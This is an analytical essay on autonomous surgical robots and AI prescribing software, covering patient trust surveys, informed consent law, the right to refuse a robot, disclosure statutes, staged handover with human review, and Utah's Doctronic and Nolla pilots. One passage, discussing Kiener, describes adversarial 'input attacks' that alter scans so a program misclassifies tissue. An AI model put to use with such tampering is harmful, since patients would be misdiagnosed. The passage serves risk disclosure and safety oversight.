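Shen and colleagues conclude that reliability, safety and efficiency drive these attitudes, but their questionnaire is too inconsistent to support much confidence in that. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely answers to questions on the same topic agree, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. For autonomous surgery, it was 0.38 for reliability and 0.34 for physical safety. If a topic had two questions whose answers varied equally, alpha would equal 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between them. An alpha of 0.38 would then mean a correlation of only 0.23, so the two questions would barely measure the same thing.

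People distinguish between a robot's movements and its decisions. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, a 2026 survey, found that 56 per cent of patients were quite or extremely willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. This fell to 43 per cent if the robot controlled the instruments and 14 per cent if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. This is close to the earlier distinction between how to cut and which risks to accept, although some of the 14 per cent might reasonably accept a robot that followed a rule they had agreed in advance.

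There is less evidence about clinicians. In *Medical students’ perceptions and curriculum preferences for robotic surgery in Oman*, 17.7 per cent of students said they would refuse robotic surgery altogether, and only 1.5 per cent were fully willing to have it. The question covered robotic surgery in general, so the students may have been thinking of a surgeon-controlled machine.

Clinicians and service users were more positive about software that helps to diagnose glue ear, a build-up of fluid in the middle ear. *Understanding AI Acceptance in Healthcare and ‘Glue Ear’ Diagnosis*, from October 2026, reports that 87.2 per cent trusted it at least "a little", including 12.8 per cent who trusted it "a great deal". The software supports a diagnosis, so these figures don't show that people would accept it without a clinician.

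### What raises trust, and whether the machine deserves it

Information about performance is the best candidate for improving calibration. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, gave 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. High accuracy, regulatory approval, a doctor's oversight and evidence that the app improved on usual care each raised the likelihood of trusting it by 14 to 19 per cent. Some labels described the app as inaccurate, so the accuracy result shows that patients at least trusted a better app more. The experiment didn't test whether they could tell a true alarm from a false one.

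An accuracy figure can also mislead. If 2 per cent of users have the heart condition, a watch that never sounds an alarm is 98 per cent accurate but misses every case. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, one participant said she probably wouldn't trust a device less than 75 per cent accurate, a threshold this watch would meet. Some participants asked a better question, which was what false alarms and missed cases would mean for them.

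Bracic and colleagues cite an experiment by Robertson and colleagues in which people were more likely to choose AI if a primary care doctor nudged them towards it. Andrea Bonezzi, one of Longoni's co-authors, recommends in an article from his business school, NYU Stern, that companies enlist doctors to verify and endorse AI recommendations. Endorsements bring trust closer to what the robot deserves only if doctors also refuse to endorse bad systems, because patients learn nothing about a robot from doctors who praise whatever the hospital has bought.

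Explanations may increase acceptance because people object to machines they don't understand. According to an article in the Harvard Business Review, people also mistakenly believe they understand how doctors make decisions. Showing them how little they know about a surgeon's reasoning might narrow the gap between their trust in surgeons and their trust in robots, without telling them anything new about the robot. Only an explanation that people can check would help them trust the robot as much as it deserves.

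Demonstrations can change opinions quickly. In *Public Perception of Robot-Assisted Spine Surgery*, the share of people who felt reassured by a robot's presence rose from 61.3 to 81.9 per cent after they watched one at work. The University Network's *Most Patients Trust Doctors Over AI, but Welcome Cancer-Detecting Tech* reports that brief exposure to one example, a tool for finding early signs of cervical cancer, increased trust in AI. A demonstration can correct misconceptions about what a machine does, but one success is very weak evidence about how often it fails.

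Another approach is to give people some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting a surgeon adjust the robot's plan might similarly increase acceptance, but the surgeon's changes could make a good plan worse.

The earlier example of 10,000 patients can show the difference between raising acceptance and improving calibration. Among the 1,000 patients with scarring, the robot would injure 20 and surgeons would injure 10. Among the other 9,000, the robot would injure 10 and surgeons would injure 40. Suppose the hospital lets every patient choose, and 70 per cent of each group choose the robot. The hospital could then show everyone a reassuring film, or tell each patient the risks for people like her.

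| | Patients without scarring who accept the robot | Patients with scarring who decline it | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 30% | 36 |
| After a reassuring film | 90% | 10% | 32 |
| After information about each group's risks | 90% | 90% | 24 |

The film prevents four injuries overall, so raising acceptance does some good when the robot is safer for most patients. But the film also causes two more injuries among patients with scarring, who were right to hesitate. Telling patients their group's risks prevents 12 injuries, but the robot treats fewer people than after the film, so a hospital that measured only acceptance would prefer the film.

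### Asking people about robots they have never met

Survey answers depend heavily on what people imagine a medical robot to be. For *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (2023), Amann, Vayena and colleagues interviewed 34 stroke survivors, relatives and health professionals. None mentioned having used medical AI in their work or treatment, and they had no common understanding of what it could do. For *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* (2023), Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou asked 17 pregnant women and new parents about an AI that would monitor babies during labour. The participants thought a trustworthy decision needed a human to mediate it, but none had received care that used the AI.

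Many people know little about even the surgical robots already in use. *Patient Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees* cites a survey in which 70.7 per cent of people at a surgical clinic had never heard of robotic surgery. Shen and colleagues cite another, from 2016, in which 21 per cent of 747 respondents believed that surgeon-controlled robots acted autonomously during operations. If someone who believes this says she would accept "robotic surgery", she may be accepting more autonomy than the researchers meant to ask about.

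Misunderstanding can also produce too much trust. The same Irish paper describes research by Pagani and colleagues in which nearly half of respondents preferred a surgeon who operated rarely but used a robot to one who operated often without one. *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, a 2026 survey in the United Arab Emirates, found that believing the robot was safe was the only factor independently associated with preferring it, but that belief could come from an advertisement as easily as from a trial.

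Opinions also go out of date. Shen and colleagues published their survey in November 2025 but collected the answers in October 2020, before most people had used an AI chatbot. Bracic and colleagues' respondents answered at the end of 2024. Neither study's respondents faced the choice a hospital patient might face between a robot available next week and a surgeon available in six months.

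## Asking the patient for consent

A patient choosing between surgery by a robot next week and by a human surgeon in six months needs to know what each option involves. The hospital also needs her consent, because operating without it is battery (unlawful touching), even if the operation goes well. Her consent is valid only if she has the mental capacity to decide, nobody forces her, and she understands the relevant facts. When the robot is fully autonomous, people disagree about whether those facts include who or what will make the decisions.

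Consent law covers surgery more fully than software. *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* (Kiener, 2020) notes that doctors don't need formal consent to prescribe a drug, although they may still have to warn the patient about it. Some US states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, according to *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020). A robot clearly needs the patient's consent to remove a gallbladder, but a program may not need it to renew a prescription.

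### When a risk is material

US states are split about evenly between two standards for what a doctor must disclose. Under the older standard, she must tell the patient what a reasonable doctor would. That standard gives little guidance about a new robot, because doctors don't yet have a custom of telling patients about it.

The other standard comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case about a young man whose surgeon had not warned him that a back operation could paralyse him. The court held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant when deciding whether to go ahead.

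The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10 per cent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, partly because she thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely. The baby was born with cerebral palsy. The court held that doctors must disclose material risks and reasonable alternatives. It added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. If a patient has told her surgeon that she dreads machines, the surgeon therefore has an extra reason to mention the robot.

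Kiener summarises the usual approach as weighing how bad a harm is against how likely it is. A risk of paralysis can be material even if it is well below 1 per cent. By the same reasoning, a hospital can't leave out the risk of bile duct injury just because its robot causes only one such injury per 1,000 operations. If its surgeons cause three per 1,000, a reasonable patient would want to know that as well.

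An uninformed patient can still lose a lawsuit under these tests. In the United States, she must usually show that the undisclosed risk harmed her and that she, or a prudent person in her position, would have decided differently if the doctor had disclosed it. A patient who recovers well and later learns that a robot operated on her by itself would fail the first requirement. She may still have a claim for battery, because courts treat an undisclosed change of surgeon differently from an undisclosed risk.

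### Does it matter who operates?

In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a 1983 New Jersey case, a man agreed to have Dr Pirozzi remove his kidney stones. Two of Pirozzi's colleagues operated instead, while he was off duty. The court held that a patient has the right to know who will operate and to refuse a substitute. In *Grabowski v. Quigley*, another doctor began a back operation before the chosen surgeon arrived, and a Pennsylvania court allowed the patient to sue for battery. The court noted that an unauthorised operation can entitle the patient to nominal damages even if it does no harm.

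A later Oklahoma case, *Hurley v. Kirk*, seems even closer, because a surgeon let someone who wasn't a doctor do significant parts of a hysterectomy. But the court's rule covered substitutions that increase the patient's risk of injury, so a hospital with a safer robot could reply that it had lowered the risk. That reply doesn't work against *Perna*, in which the patient's right didn't depend on the substitutes being worse surgeons.

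Cohen thinks the comparison with a change of surgeon is strongest when the machine completely replaces the doctor and the treatment is surgery. Both are true of an autonomous surgical robot. The comparison is weaker if the patient never chose a particular surgeon, because the New Jersey court accepted that someone may agree to let any member of a group operate. But a patient who agrees to "any of our surgeons" would not normally expect that to include a machine.

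Many people also care whether a robot or a doctor operates, even when they are told that the robot is better. Cohen describes a survey, published by the consulting firm PwC in 2017, that asked more than 11,000 people whether they would have a robot operate on them instead of a doctor if studies showed that the robot was better at it. For major surgery, 69 per cent of Nigerians were willing, compared with 27 per cent of people in the UK, where 58 per cent were unwilling. The answers are old and hypothetical. They also can't settle what a reasonable patient would want to know, because "reasonable" is partly a judgement about what people ought to care about. But it would be odd to call a fact immaterial when it would lead more than half of a country's patients to refuse.

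Some people compare AI to an ordinary tool. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture they use. A patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said he didn't ask his plumber which tools he used, but another patient in that study wanted to know when AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. The plumber comparison suits software that advises a doctor. A fully autonomous robot is more like a machine that the plumber sends to do the job in his place, and most customers would expect to be told about that.

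### The dispute over disclosure

Cohen concludes that US law generally doesn't require doctors to disclose that AI helped them form a recommendation. A doctor also draws on lectures, journal articles and memories of earlier patients, and nobody expects her to list them all. Cohen sees a stronger case for disclosure when the patient asks, when the system is opaque, when it has an unusually large role in the decision, when the hospital uses it to save money, or when the treatment is surgery. An autonomous surgical robot would meet at least two of these conditions and possibly all five. The argument that AI is just another input to a doctor's reasoning also fails, because no doctor's reasoning would be involved.

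Opacity alone is a weaker reason to ask for consent, since a doctor can have good evidence that a program works even if she can't explain it. Cohen contrasts such a program with a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A patient would want to know if her doctor had consulted one, because the doctor has no reason to think it works. Iong asks whether patients can give informed consent to care that even experts can't explain. They can, if they know how often it succeeds, how it fails and what else they could choose.

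Kiener argues that doctors should disclose particular risks of AI, including cyberattacks. In an "input attack", someone tampers with the data a program receives but not the program itself. Small changes to a scan, invisible to a person, can make a program classify harmless tissue as cancer with more than 99 per cent confidence. Some US courts require doctors to disclose only risks inherent in a procedure, which seems to exclude crimes by outsiders. Kiener replies that this vulnerability is inherent, because even a program that works perfectly can be open to such an attack.

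His reply is convincing about the kind of risk, but he has less evidence about how likely it is. The attacks he cites were mostly on hospital networks, and they don't show how often anyone alters a scan in a way that changes a patient's treatment. One sentence about this risk in the consent conversation is probably enough. The risk matters more, though, when no clinician reviews the decision, because a doctor who has examined the patient might notice that a scan doesn't fit her.

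Kiener also wants doctors to disclose the risk of bias. He cites evidence that Black women with breast cancer were less likely than white women to be tested for high-risk mutations, despite a similar risk of having them, so a program that relies on those test results could misjudge Black women's risk. *Race in the Machine*, a law review article, argues that people of colour should be told during the consent process when a technology that probably encodes past inequities is managing their health. But a general warning gives patients little to act on. They would learn more from the robot's injury rate among people like them, or from an admission that nobody has measured it.

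Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects a general duty to disclose. He finds the arguments from risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy unconvincing. He also warns that mandatory disclosure could harm patients by giving others a way to avoid accountability when someone misuses a system.

Hatherley's conclusion is about systems that clinicians use, so it doesn't automatically apply to a robot that replaces them. His warning still applies, because a hospital that used the robot on patients it should have sent to surgeons might cite the patients' signatures in its defense. A consent form should therefore state that the patient gives up no legal rights by signing it.

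The health law professor Michelle Mello and her colleagues Char and Xu take a middle position. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises their concern that telling patients about every AI tool would overwhelm them and erode trust. They argue that a hospital should ask for consent, only inform the patient, or do neither, depending on how much physical harm the tool could do and whether the patient could act on the information, such as by opting out. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) explains that they left out autonomous AI because it is rare, but the same two criteria can easily be applied to it.

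| Autonomous system | Possible physical harm | What the patient could do if she knew | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that removes gallbladders | Serious and immediate | Choose a surgeon | Ask for consent |
| Program that renews prescriptions | Serious, but a pharmacist may catch the error | Ask for a doctor, or watch for side effects | Tell her and let her opt out |
| Program that reads eye photographs | Missed disease | See an eye specialist | Tell her and let her opt out |
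| Program that schedules cleaning | Very little | Nothing | Neither |

The second question is flawed because a hospital that gets rid of its surgeons gives patients fewer options and so appears to owe them less information. But a patient who can't opt out might still go to another hospital or postpone the operation, and she needs to know what happened if she wants to complain. Mello and her colleagues partly address this by asking organisations to be open about their use of AI even when they needn't tell each patient.

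Doctors have good reason not to overwhelm patients with a list of dozens of background programs, but they should still tell patients about the machine that will perform the operation. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* proposes simple disclosure for low-risk systems, informed consent or refusal for high-risk ones, and a form of assent for those in between. Any sensible version of that scale would put autonomous surgery at the top.

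### Refusing the robot

In 2020 the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should be able to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Their first reason is that doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it. Their second is the bias and opacity of AI systems. Their third is that a patient may rationally worry about AI's effects on society and not want to contribute to them.

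*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts this right but objects to basing it on rational interests, because someone would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. This objection seems correct. A competent adult may refuse an operation for a foolish reason or no reason at all, so it would be strange to require a better reason for refusing the machine.

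A patient's right to refuse a robot doesn't by itself entitle her to a human surgeon. Holm (2024) also calls for a right to "human only" care, which would. Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, take a similar view of partly automated surgery. If a patient understands that the automated operation has better results but still prefers the older one, they think the surgeon should perform it or refer her to someone who can.

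One objection is that the surgeon will do worse than the robot. At the injury rates in the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 500 refusals a year would lead to about one extra injury. Patients should understand this difference, but the choice is theirs because they are the ones taking the risk. A surgeon could reasonably decline to operate by hand if her results had become so much worse than the robot's that doing so was no longer acceptable care.

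Cost is a better objection to respecting refusal because other people bear it. Suppose 2,000 patients a year refuse, and an operation by a surgeon costs $1,500 more than one by the robot. The extra $3 million would pay for 600 robotic operations at $5,000 each. But some of that money may be worth spending anyway to maintain surgeons' skills. If the hospital already reserves 1,000 operations a year for that purpose, 1,000 of the patients who refuse can have those, and respecting refusal adds only $1.5 million.

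If more patients refuse the robot than human surgeons can treat, some will have to wait. It seems fair for patients who could safely have the robot but refuse it to wait longer than those who can't. Making those who refuse pay the extra $1,500 would be harder to defend, because only patients who could afford it could then refuse.

For diagnostic software, a second opinion may satisfy patients who would otherwise refuse. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2022) argues that patients should have a right to one, but that it needn't come from a doctor. A second program could be quicker and more accurate than a doctor, provided it doesn't share the first one's training data and faults. This doesn't help a patient who objects to any diagnosis by machine, or one already on the operating table.

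### Demanding the robot

A patient may instead want the robot to perform an operation that her surgeon plans to do. Patients generally have a stronger right to refuse treatment than to demand it, because a demand requires someone else to act. But a patient can only ask for an option she knows about. The American Medical Association's ethics code does not deal directly with robotic surgery (Young, 2023, *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions Related to Robotic Surgery*), but it gives patients a right to discuss the benefits, risks and costs of appropriate alternatives.

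In the UK, doctors have some discretion over which alternative treatments to mention. The Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that a doctor need not mention a treatment if she judges it unsuitable and a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment. A surgeon could therefore leave out an experimental robot. It would be much harder to justify not mentioning an approved robot in the same hospital that causes a third as many injuries, particularly since the surgeon may be reluctant to recommend a robot that would replace her.

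The robot might also be the wrong choice for the person demanding it. In the earlier example, patients with scarring faced a 1 per cent risk of injury with a surgeon and 2 per cent with the robot. If such a patient wants the robot merely because she likes the technology, the hospital may refuse. But the robot would be safer for her if she had to wait six months for the surgeon and the wait carried a 3 per cent risk of equally serious harm.

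### When no human surgeon is available

Consent can be voluntary even when the patient has only one option. People consent to the only drug that works for their disease, and a patient in a town without a surgeon can likewise consent to a robot. But her consent becomes suspect if the hospital lies about the alternatives or threatens to withhold other care.

It also matters why the patient has no alternative to the robot. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) criticises "front-door consent", in which patients must accept a clinic's standard terms or go without its care. Suppose a hospital dismisses its surgeons to save money and then asks each patient to consent to surgery by the robot. A patient's signature permits her own operation, but it does not show that she or anyone else approved of dismissing the surgeons. The hospital should consult the public before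 it removes the choice of a human surgeon, and should help people who object to find one elsewhere.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends respecting a patient's refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or inferior care. If the robot is better than a surgeon, a hospital can't meet the last condition in full, because the surgeon's care is then inferior by definition. The hospital can still promise that patients who refuse the robot will get a competent surgeon and won't be given a worse one as punishment.

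In an emergency, doctors may treat a patient who can't consent if waiting would be dangerous and they know of no refusal. Someone must still choose whether the robot or a surgeon operates. The robot is a reasonable choice if it has been shown to do better in emergencies. Good results in planned operations aren't enough to show this. If the two are about equally safe, the hospital should use the surgeon, because many people would object to the robot and the patient can't be asked. A patient who is awake can still refuse, and it takes only a few seconds to tell her that a machine will operate by itself.

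When patients lack capacity long-term, as in advanced dementia, a relative or other representative usually decides, or doctors act in the patient's best interests. In both cases, the patient's earlier wishes count. People with strong views could use an advance directive to refuse autonomous surgery or ask for it. Parents decide for young children, but a court can overrule a refusal that would seriously endanger the child. A parent's dislike of robots would therefore carry less weight as the robots' safety advantage over human doctors grew.

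### Why consent cannot replace proof of safety

A patient's consent can make an operation permissible without making the robot safe. Suppose a surgeon truthfully tells a patient that a robot has completed eight operations without a failure. She may find this reassuring, although eight successes are weak evidence that the robot is safe. The hospital has statisticians who can see the problem, and it would be unfair to make the patient responsible for spotting it.

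Cohen thinks doctors have more reason to disclose AI when they lack good grounds for believing it works. Spector-Bagdady and London answer that asking the patient's permission doesn't make it right to use a system the doctor has good reason to believe is faulty. They want hospitals to establish that a system is safe, effective and fair before working out which choices belong to the patient.

Some people must be allowed to use a robot before its safety is certain, because proving its safety requires human trials. A volunteer can understand that the risk is unknown and agree to take it, as people do in first trials of drugs. Chappell and Teven therefore seem too pessimistic when they doubt that true informed consent is possible for a procedure without extensive clinical experience. But before any trial, an ethics committee must decide whether evidence from animals and simulations shows that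 the risk is reasonable, and reject the trial if it doesn't, however many people volunteer.

Proof of safety cannot replace consent. It would still be wrong for a robot with a perfect record in 100,000 operations to operate on a competent patient who had refused.

### What the law requires hospitals to disclose

The United States has no national rule on telling patients about AI. The law professor Sara Gerke, in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), says there is little case law and that consent doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, also find the law uncertain and suggest building on shared decision-making. Some states have passed their own laws, and the European Union has rules that cover parts of the problem.

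| Law | Main duty | How it applies to a fully autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, in effect from January 2025 | Label clinical messages that generative AI writes for patients and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them | Covers a chatbot that advises patients alone, but not a robot that only operates |
| Texas SB 1188, in effect from September 2025 | Practitioners must disclose their use of AI for diagnosis and review the records it creates | Assumes that a practitioner is involved |
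| Texas HB 149, in effect from January 2026 | Providers must disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the day it begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | Appears to cover surgery as well as software |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), in effect from August 2026 | People must be able to tell that they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious | Covers chatbots, but it is unclear whether an unconscious patient "interacts" with a robot |
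| Italy's Law 132/2025, Article 7 | Patients have a right to know when AI is used in their care | Covers the robot, but also leaves clinical decisions to doctors |

The review of AI in gynecology and obstetrics describes the EU and Italian disclosure duties, but the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, may matter more for autonomous systems. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. When such a decision uses health data, it generally requires the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case suitable safeguards. A program that refused someone a treatment would probably fall under this rule. It is much less clear whether each cut by a surgical robot counts as a separate "decision".

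Most of these laws require notice rather than consent. A Texas hospital could satisfy HB 149 by telling a patient about the robot on the morning of her operation, after she had fasted, taken time off work and changed into a gown. Ordinary consent law still applies, and it gives the hospital a reason to discuss the robot with her weeks earlier. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that legal analyses from the United States, the UK and Germany suggest existing law can handle AI through concepts such as material risk and reasonable alternatives, perhaps with more detailed disclosure while a technology is experimental.

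### A model conversation

Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, says hospitals should tell patients that they use an AI tool, what it does, roughly how it works, what the clinician's role is, why they think it improves care, how they monitor it, and what choice the patient has. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* adds that patients should know which decisions remain under human control. Before an autonomous operation, the hospital should also give patients numbers, say frankly what nobody knows, and name who will be accountable for harm.

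The 58-year-old woman with gallstones has decided to have her gallbladder out. Several weeks before the operation, her surgeon gives her a sheet with the figures below, which are invented for this example.

| Out of 1,000 patients like you | Robot, in 2 weeks | Surgeon, in 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Bile duct injury within a year | 1 | 3 |
| Second procedure to remove part of the gallbladder | 12 | 8 |
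| Wound infection | 15 | 15 |
| Emergency admission for gallstones during the wait | 8 | 40 |

The surgeon could begin like this:

"You've decided to have the operation, so now we need to decide who does it. I can do it, or a robot can do it by itself. The robot would decide where to grip, what to cut and when to stop. I wouldn't steer it, and nobody would approve each step."

"I worry most about injury to the bile duct, because repairing it can take major surgery. Out of 1,000 people like you, we'd expect it to happen to about one if the robot operates and three if our surgeons do. So 999 people would avoid it with the robot, and 997 with our surgeons. The robot is more cautious when things look unclear, so a few more of its patients need a second procedure."

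She should then explain how sure she is of the figures:

"The robot's figure comes from 6,000 operations, in which six people had this injury. The true rate could be lower than one in 1,000, or a bit higher than two in 1,000. An independent team counted the injuries, and the software hasn't changed since. Nobody has followed these patients for more than two years. There could be a fault we haven't seen yet, or someone could tamper with the robot's images. I think both are unlikely, but I can't give you a number for either."

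The patient also needs to know what a human could do during the operation:

"I'll be in the room, and the nurse and I can both stop the robot. It would take me about a minute to take over, so I might not be able to prevent a sudden wrong cut. In about 30 out of 1,000 operations, the robot stops and asks a surgeon to finish. If you choose the robot, you're also agreeing that I can finish the operation if that happens. If it can't safely identify the bile duct, it will leave part of the gallbladder behind, as you and I agreed. If it finds something we haven't talked about, it will call me. I'll leave whatever it finds alone until you wake up, unless waiting would put your life in danger."

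Courts have sometimes required doctors to disclose financial interests that could affect their judgement. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, a doctor had not told his patient that he planned to develop a cell line from the patient's spleen. The surgeon should therefore mention money when she explains who is responsible:

"If the robot harms you, the hospital will be responsible. You can bring a claim to the hospital without first working out whether the software, the manufacturer or I caused the problem. You don't give up any rights by signing. The hospital saves about $400 when it uses the robot, but I'm paid the same either way.

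"If you'd rather have me operate, that's fine, and you don't have to give a reason. You can change your mind at any time before the anaesthetic. You can still decide not to have surgery, though you'd probably have more attacks."

The hospital can make the promise about claims only if it has accepted that responsibility. Finally, the surgeon should ask the patient to explain the choice in her own words. If she says that the surgeon will guide the robot, she hasn't understood what she is agreeing to, and the surgeon should explain it again before asking her to sign.

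## Handing over in stages and taking control back

A patient can consent to a robot with a short track record as long as she knows how short it is, but the hospital still has to decide how much authority that record justifies. Surgeons earn authority gradually. A trainee practises on models, operates with a senior surgeon beside her, and eventually works alone on the procedures she has mastered. A hospital can treat a robot in much the same way, giving it more authority as good results accumulate and less if they get worse.

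### Five stages

A handover could have five stages, with conditions along these lines:

| Stage | What the robot does | Evidence needed to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench tests | Works on simulators, stored cases or organs | Success on cases like the hospital's own, including deliberately difficult ones | A serious failure that engineers can't explain |
| Silent running | Receives live data and records decisions that nobody acts on | Decisions at least as good as the clinicians', by an independent standard | Clearly worse results than on the bench |
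| Review of every decision | Proposes a decision, which a clinician approves or rejects | Few enough serious errors, in enough cases to be confident | A dangerous error that could recur |
| Review of samples | Acts alone, and clinicians check some decisions afterwards | Patients' outcomes at least as good as expected | More harm than expected |
| Release within fixed limits | Acts alone on listed kinds of case and escalates the rest | Continued good results | An alarm from monitoring, or a substantial change in the software or the patients |

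Before each stage begins, the hospital should set the results the robot must achieve, because people who have spent a year and several million dollars on it will be tempted to decide that whatever it achieved was good enough.

During silent running, the clinicians treating the patient must not see the machine's answer, or the comparison will partly measure their willingness to copy it. This is easy to arrange for a program that renews prescriptions. A surgical robot could watch an operation through the camera and record where it would cut, but this tests only its judgement, because it never touches the patient. Once the surgeon cuts somewhere else, the robot also faces a situation its own plan would not have produced. So when it starts operating on patients, some of its skills have been tested only on animals, which is a good reason for a surgeon to approve each step at first.

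When clinicians review every decision, automation bias can make the machine look better than it is, because a reviewer who approves a bad decision also keeps it out of the error count. Reviewers can reduce this problem by recording their own decision before they see the machine's, at least in a random share of cases.

Reviewing samples takes much less work, but it is a poor way to catch rare, dangerous errors. If clinicians check a random 10 per cent of decisions, the chance that they miss all of k dangerous errors is 0.9ᵏ, which is 59 per cent for five errors. The machine would have to make 22 such errors before clinicians had a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one, or 45 if they checked only 5 per cent of decisions. They should therefore also check cases where something may have gone wrong, such as patients who complained or ended up in hospital.

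### Utah's prescribing programmes

Utah has written similar stages into agreements with companies whose software prescribes drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can agree to suspend certain rules while a company tests a product, but the agency that regulates the industry must join the agreement. Patients keep their right to sue while the rules are suspended.

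Doctronic's program renews existing prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The program checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and new illnesses. It then either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. Nolla Health's app goes further by starting new treatment. It scores acne from photographs of the patient's face and picks a cream or gel.

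The Doctronic terms below come from Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The Nolla terms come from an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), and two news reports, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

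| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 190, for long-term conditions and common complaints | Eight acne treatments applied to the skin |
| Doctors approve each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors reviewing |
| Doctors check each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
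| Pass marks for moving on | None in the agreement | 95% agreement with doctors and no missed "hard stops" |
| Reports of harm | Any that the company becomes aware of | Within 24 hours |

Doctronic's 250 refers to patients in the signed agreement, but a law firm's summary, Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes it as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement lists at least nine classes, from blood thinners to contraceptives. If 250 patients were spread evenly across nine classes, each class would have about 28, and 28 cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 10 per cent. With 250 error-free cases in every class, the limit would be about 1.2 per cent.

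Even 1.2 per cent would mean 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000. Nolla's 100 patients would provide weaker evidence, because even with no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. Nolla also doesn't need a perfect score to move to the next stage. If it agreed with doctors in 95 of 100 cases, its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10 per cent.

The rule about hard stops is stricter, but it may rest on very few cases. A hard stop is a reason not to give someone the drug, such as pregnancy. If only ten of the first 100 patients have one, and the app catches all ten, its true miss rate for hard stops could still be as high as 26 per cent. The state could add simulated patients with hard stops until there were enough to test this properly. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the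 company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. That could be strong evidence, depending on how many of those cases had hard stops and who judged the answers.

### Does either program act without prior review?

Neither program is fully autonomous yet, according to the latest published accounts. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic was still in its first phase in August 2026. In October, Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) stated that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. Nolla began on 5 October with doctors reviewing its prescriptions, and HealthDay reported a month later that the reduction in review was still to come.

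Doctronic's own doctors supplied the results for the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. A second doctor reviewed the rest and approved about two-thirds, bringing the share approved by at least one doctor to 97 per cent. Because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases, this review could raise the approval rate but not lower it.

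The program escalated the other 28 per cent of cases, and doctors considered 31 per cent of these escalations overly cautious. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could make the program more useful, but the cautious version's safety record would no longer fully apply. The company would need new evidence on the kinds of cases the program had started to approve.

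Figures to the end of September are less reassuring. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing data that the broadcaster KUER published, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If the AI had completed all 13, they made up more than 2 per cent of its completed renewals. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so they presumably stopped these 13, which a program acting alone would have sent to the pharmacy.

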